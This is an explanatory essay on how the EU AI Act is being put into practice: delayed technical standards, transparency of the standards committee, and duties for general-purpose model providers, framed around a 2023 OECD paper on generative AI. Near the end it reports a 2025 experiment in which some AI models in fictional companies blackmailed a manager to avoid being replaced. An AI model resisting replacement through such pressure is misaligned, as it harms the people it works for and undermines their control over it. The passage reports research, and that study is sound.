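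The delay also has a lasting effect, because a provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the duties apply can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The hiring software company therefore gained 16 more months to launch a product that would be exempt. Most software companies update their products constantly, so how much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change.

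Lorenz had reported the planners' assumption that standards would be ready when the law applied. This may still prove true, but only because the legislators postponed that date. His own guess that it could take years was sound, since more than six years will have passed between his paper and the first high-risk duties taking effect.

### Can standards bodies decide questions about rights?

Lorenz's warning that standards bodies cannot fill gaps left by politics seems to conflict with the AI Act, which relies on such bodies to work out the details of requirements that protect fundamental rights. He described both in the same paper but did not discuss how they fit together.

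They are easier to reconcile than they look. Lorenz was thinking mainly of international AI policy, where states had failed to agree on a framework. In Europe, elected politicians have since passed a law, and many of the details they left open are technical. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and engineers are the right people to decide what a useful log contains.

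Other details are political. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify how large a risk of unfair rejection a job applicant should have to accept. A standard that set this limit would fill the kind of gap Lorenz had in mind. Gonzalez Torres and Ali-Vehmas (2024), in *Governing through Standards*, point out that the Commission, in its draft request, told the standards bodies to take account of policy objectives such as respect for the Union's values. They consider this complicated for organisations that belong to a diverse worldwide network.

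In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. As the Ombudsman summarised the complaint, the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on JTC 21 or whose interests those members represent. The committee's minutes were not public either, and the campaigners argued that big technology companies dominated its work. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported that the Ombudsman had opened an inquiry that September.

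The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. But two days later her office announced, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), that she had asked the Commission for more transparency. Her inquiry covered only whether the Commission had done its job properly, which it could do while companies still held most of the seats. Without a public list of members, outsiders can't easily check the claim about big technology companies.

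Some people who favour standards object to this use of them for a different reason. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels Regulatory Assertiveness Collides with Standards Development Process Diplomacy* argues that standards written solely to implement a regulation encourage "walled gardens around markets", and that they could conflict with World Trade Organization guidelines if the process isn't open and based on consensus. Lorenz had some sympathy with this view, writing that standardisation works best when it is global and that regional bodies like CEN and CENELEC can complicate things. But a global standard would have to suit countries with different ideas about rights, so it would probably be even vaguer than the Act on the questions that matter most here.

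The defence of this process is that the Commission controls it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission explained how it requests harmonised standards, reviews them and decides whether to publish their references. It can refuse publication or limit it to part of a standard. Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard, even after publication. Courts have the final say on what the Act means, regardless of what JTC 21 has written. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. This gives the public a strong claim to read the finished texts, but not the minutes of the meetings that produced them.

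The Commission can also bypass the standards bodies by adopting "common specifications", its own technical rules, which give the same presumption of conformity. The Act allows this when the bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from what the Commission asked for or don't adequately address fundamental rights. It also requires that no suitable standard is already in the Official Journal or expected there within a reasonable time. Member state representatives vote on the specifications. The specifications are somewhat stricter than harmonised standards, because a provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least as good.

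On paper, this answers most of the criticism. But although the Commission could point to a missed deadline from the spring of 2025 onwards, in July 2026 the legislators still listed common specifications as late. When the standards didn't arrive, the EU changed the date of the law and kept waiting for JTC 21. The Commission may have judged that the standards were close enough, or that it lacked the engineers to write the rules itself. Either way, a power to replace the standards bodies gives little control over them if they have no reason to expect the Commission to use it.

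The balance between the EU and the standard setters may still change. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, describe the relationship as dynamic, partly because AI policy has become more important to geopolitics and trade. Lorenz had expected this political pressure to grow.

Common specifications would suit his position best where a requirement depends on a political choice, such as how much unequal treatment is acceptable in hiring. Member states would at least vote on the answer. But commissioners and their officials aren't elected either, and a single threshold for every employer could easily be wrong for many of them. A more modest option is for JTC 21 to require providers to state which measure of fairness they chose, give their reasons and publish the results. Such a standard would give the hiring software company less certainty than it wants, but authorities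 and courts could still judge the company's choice, and engineers would not have made that choice for everyone in advance.

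## Generative AI and foundation models: the OECD paper of 2023 and the EU's rules

The Commission wrote its 2021 draft of the AI Act mainly for systems with a set purpose, such as screening job applicants. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, could write a job advert, a computer program or a false news story. It is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence* (Lorenz, Perset and Berryhill, 2023) sets out the problems this created for governments. The OECD, where Karine Perset and Jamie Berryhill worked on AI policy, published the paper to help policy makers address them. Earlier that year the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had discussed generative AI and asked the OECD and other organisations to work on it, according to the OECD's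 *Generative AI Issues*.

Lorenz is the OECD paper's first-named author, but the order of names doesn't show who wrote which part. The OECD labels it a working paper, and many people normally contribute to such papers before publication, so it is weak evidence of his own views. He seems to have published no statement of his own on how the AI Act should treat foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. SNV published a brief on the subject, Maham and Küspert's *Governing General Purpose AI* (2023), but Lorenz was not one of its authors.

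The paper covers the rapid spread of generative AI, the quality of information, copyright, jobs and longer-term risks. It has little to do with his earlier subjects. Technical standards appear among its possible remedies, but neither foreign policy nor the supply of chips is a main topic.

### How the technology works and what the paper feared

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. Developers then usually train it further on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the second. The trained model writes fluently, but this training does not guarantee that what it writes is true.

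False information was one of the paper's main concerns. According to Griffiths's summary, *OECD paper on initial policy considerations for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, people were becoming less able to tell AI-generated content from human work, which could do harm on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Lorenz and his co-authors suggested larger models, models that cite their sources, hidden marks (watermarks) in AI-generated content and software to detect such content, but added that these measures were "widely expected to be insufficient".

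Models also repeat prejudices in their training data, for instance by linking certain jobs with women's names. The paper's remedies include more careful selection of data, audits and further training on human feedback. However, the OECD's summary of *Initial policy considerations* (2023) also lists human feedback as one way discrimination gets into a model, since the people who compare the answers have prejudices too.

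The paper mostly raises questions about copyright. Developers had trained models on protected works, largely without asking the owners, and it was unclear whether this was legal. It was also unclear who, if anyone, owned what a model produced, although most countries agreed that a work made by a machine alone had no copyright.

The OECD's summary cites the organisation's *Employment Outlook* of 2023, which reported that occupations at the highest risk of automation account for about 27% of employment. This figure is the share of workers in those occupations, not a forecast of job losses, and it covers older kinds of automation as well as AI. The paper itself predicted that generative AI would affect highly skilled work more than before and create some new tasks in which people would do better than machines.

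The paper's discussion of the longer term was more speculative. It covered models that might seek power or act with growing independence, and "collective disempowerment", a slow loss of human control over decisions. The OECD's summary describes these ideas as fiercely debated. The paper illustrated the state of the art with exam results for OpenAI's GPT models, improving pictures from the image generator Midjourney, and a simulated town in which AI characters planned their days. These examples are now out of date, since by 2026 companies were selling AI agents that could work on real software for hours.

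The paper lists regulation, ethics frameworks, technical standards, audits and controls on how developers release models as responses to risks on this scale. Governments with very different laws could all accept this list, but it sets no priorities. The experts at the OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023), held that May, were more specific. Some wanted developers to show evidence of safety before release, as makers of digital health products do. They also warned that outsiders can't properly evaluate a model if they can only send it questions, without access to the model itself or information about its data.

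They disagreed about what governments should regulate, a question the EU would soon debate too. Some favoured rules for applications, arguing that these would also affect model developers further up the supply chain. If a hospital could only buy software with fair training data, the software company would demand such data from whoever made the model. Others thought governments should regulate the models directly by requiring developers to test them for dangerous capabilities.

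### The dispute over foundation models

The European Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the Council, wanted stricter rules for the most capable foundation models. On 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy refused, and the talks stalled, as Bareis (2023) describes. The three governments preferred codes of conduct for the models and binding rules for their uses. Germany had a young company to protect, Aleph Alpha, and France had Mistral. In 2018 Harhoff and colleagues had hoped that Germany and France would lead Europe on AI together.

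The negotiators reached a compromise in December, but Genna (2024) writes in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that uncertainty lasted until member states' representatives approved the text on 2 February 2024. The Act now regulates foundation models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models", as well as uses of AI.

The case for regulating models directly is stronger than the three governments acknowledged. Suppose the company with forty employees that sells hiring software builds its product on a model from OpenAI or Google. If the rules covered only applications, the company would have to answer for a model it didn't make, and it is too small a customer to insist on seeing how the developer made it. Some misuse also involves no regulated application, such as when a criminal asks a chatbot to help write malicious software.

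### What model providers must do

Since 2 August 2025, providers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

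The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm, for example to public safety or fundamental rights, from the most capable models. Providers of such models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. This total is commonly estimated by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. The developers' published figures give the following results.

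| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

DeepSeek built R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, by training DeepSeek-V3 further, and R1 probably stayed below the threshold. A developer that uses its chips efficiently can therefore avoid the presumption of systemic risk with a model as capable as one above the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The threshold is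 crude, but a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when it can't yet estimate the model's abilities.

Companies that adapt somebody else's model usually don't have these duties. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company itself becomes a provider if its changes take more than about a third of the computation used for the original model. If the hiring software company trained a large model further on a few thousand applications, it would use far less than that.

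The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, because there were no harmonised standards for these models. Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office drafted it, with comments from about a thousand participants. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May by about two months, a much shorter delay than for the standards on high-risk systems. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

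Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while other providers must show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines as large as those for breaking the high-risk rules. Some experts at the OECD's roundtable had wanted more than fines, which they thought did little to deter very profitable companies. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

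### Which risks the rules cover

The Act deals with false information mainly through labels. Since August 2026 companies that offer generative AI have had to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, although systems already on sale got a few more months. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) must disclose this. These rules cover AI systems and their users, separately from the duties for models. They help with honest companies, but a propagandist can run a downloaded model and remove the mark. The Digital Services Act covers the spread of falsehoods, requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate.

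Newer evidence supports the paper's concern, though it involves conversation rather than forged content. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss politics with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A watermark would not help, because people who use a chatbot already know they are talking to a machine. The code of practice comes closer to addressing the problem, since it requires signatories to assess the most capable models for "harmful manipulation".

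The EU's rules for general-purpose models do not forbid biased models. Providers must document how they looked for bias in their data, and those with the most capable models may have to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. Equality law protects rejected job applicants, as will the rules for high-risk systems from December 2027. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found in 2025 that eight models trained to avoid open prejudice still made stereotyped associations, for example about race and gender. This suggests that human feedback, one of the paper's remedies, can hide bias without removing it.

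The copyright duties address more of the paper's questions, though not the main one. EU law already lets companies copy works for analysis if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't objected. Providers must now have a policy for recognising such objections. They must also name their main sources of training data, but not every work, so a novelist may still be unable to find out whether a model was trained on a particular book. The duties don't settle whether training breaks copyright or who owns the results, which remain matters for copyright law and the courts.

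Courts in different countries have started to answer these questions differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) treats both questions as unsettled in the United States. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. That November a court in Munich found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. These rulings support the OECD paper's concern about differences between legal systems.

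These rules barely deal with jobs. The Act will require employers to tell workers before using high-risk AI on them, but it gives nobody a right to keep a job that a model can do. Job losses are left to employment law, such as the duty to consult workers' representatives before mass redundancies, and to spending on training and benefits. The evidence so far on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 and 2026 that young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI were falling behind their peers, but they didn't find widespread job losses. These findings are more consistent with the paper's expectation that AI would reach skilled work than with the alarming reading of the 27% figure.

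The rules for systemic risk cover some of the longer-term dangers, which is perhaps surprising given how speculative these seemed in 2023. The code requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control over a model and the risk that it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There is now some experimental evidence for the risk of losing control. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies, and some blackmailed a manager to avoid being replaced. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the test shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be in normal use.

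Collective disempowerment is harder to regulate this way, because it could result from millions of people relying on models that each work as intended. The OECD's *Risks and Unknowns*, a web page on generative AI, adds that a few companies and governments could end up controlling most AI resources. This danger is the closest to Lorenz's work on chips and cloud providers, but the duties for general-purpose models don't address it, which leaves it to competition law and industrial policy.

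Even for loss of control, the code lets each company propose how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can object, but it needs staff who can tell a careful safety test from a superficial one, and the companies it supervises are competing to hire the same people.
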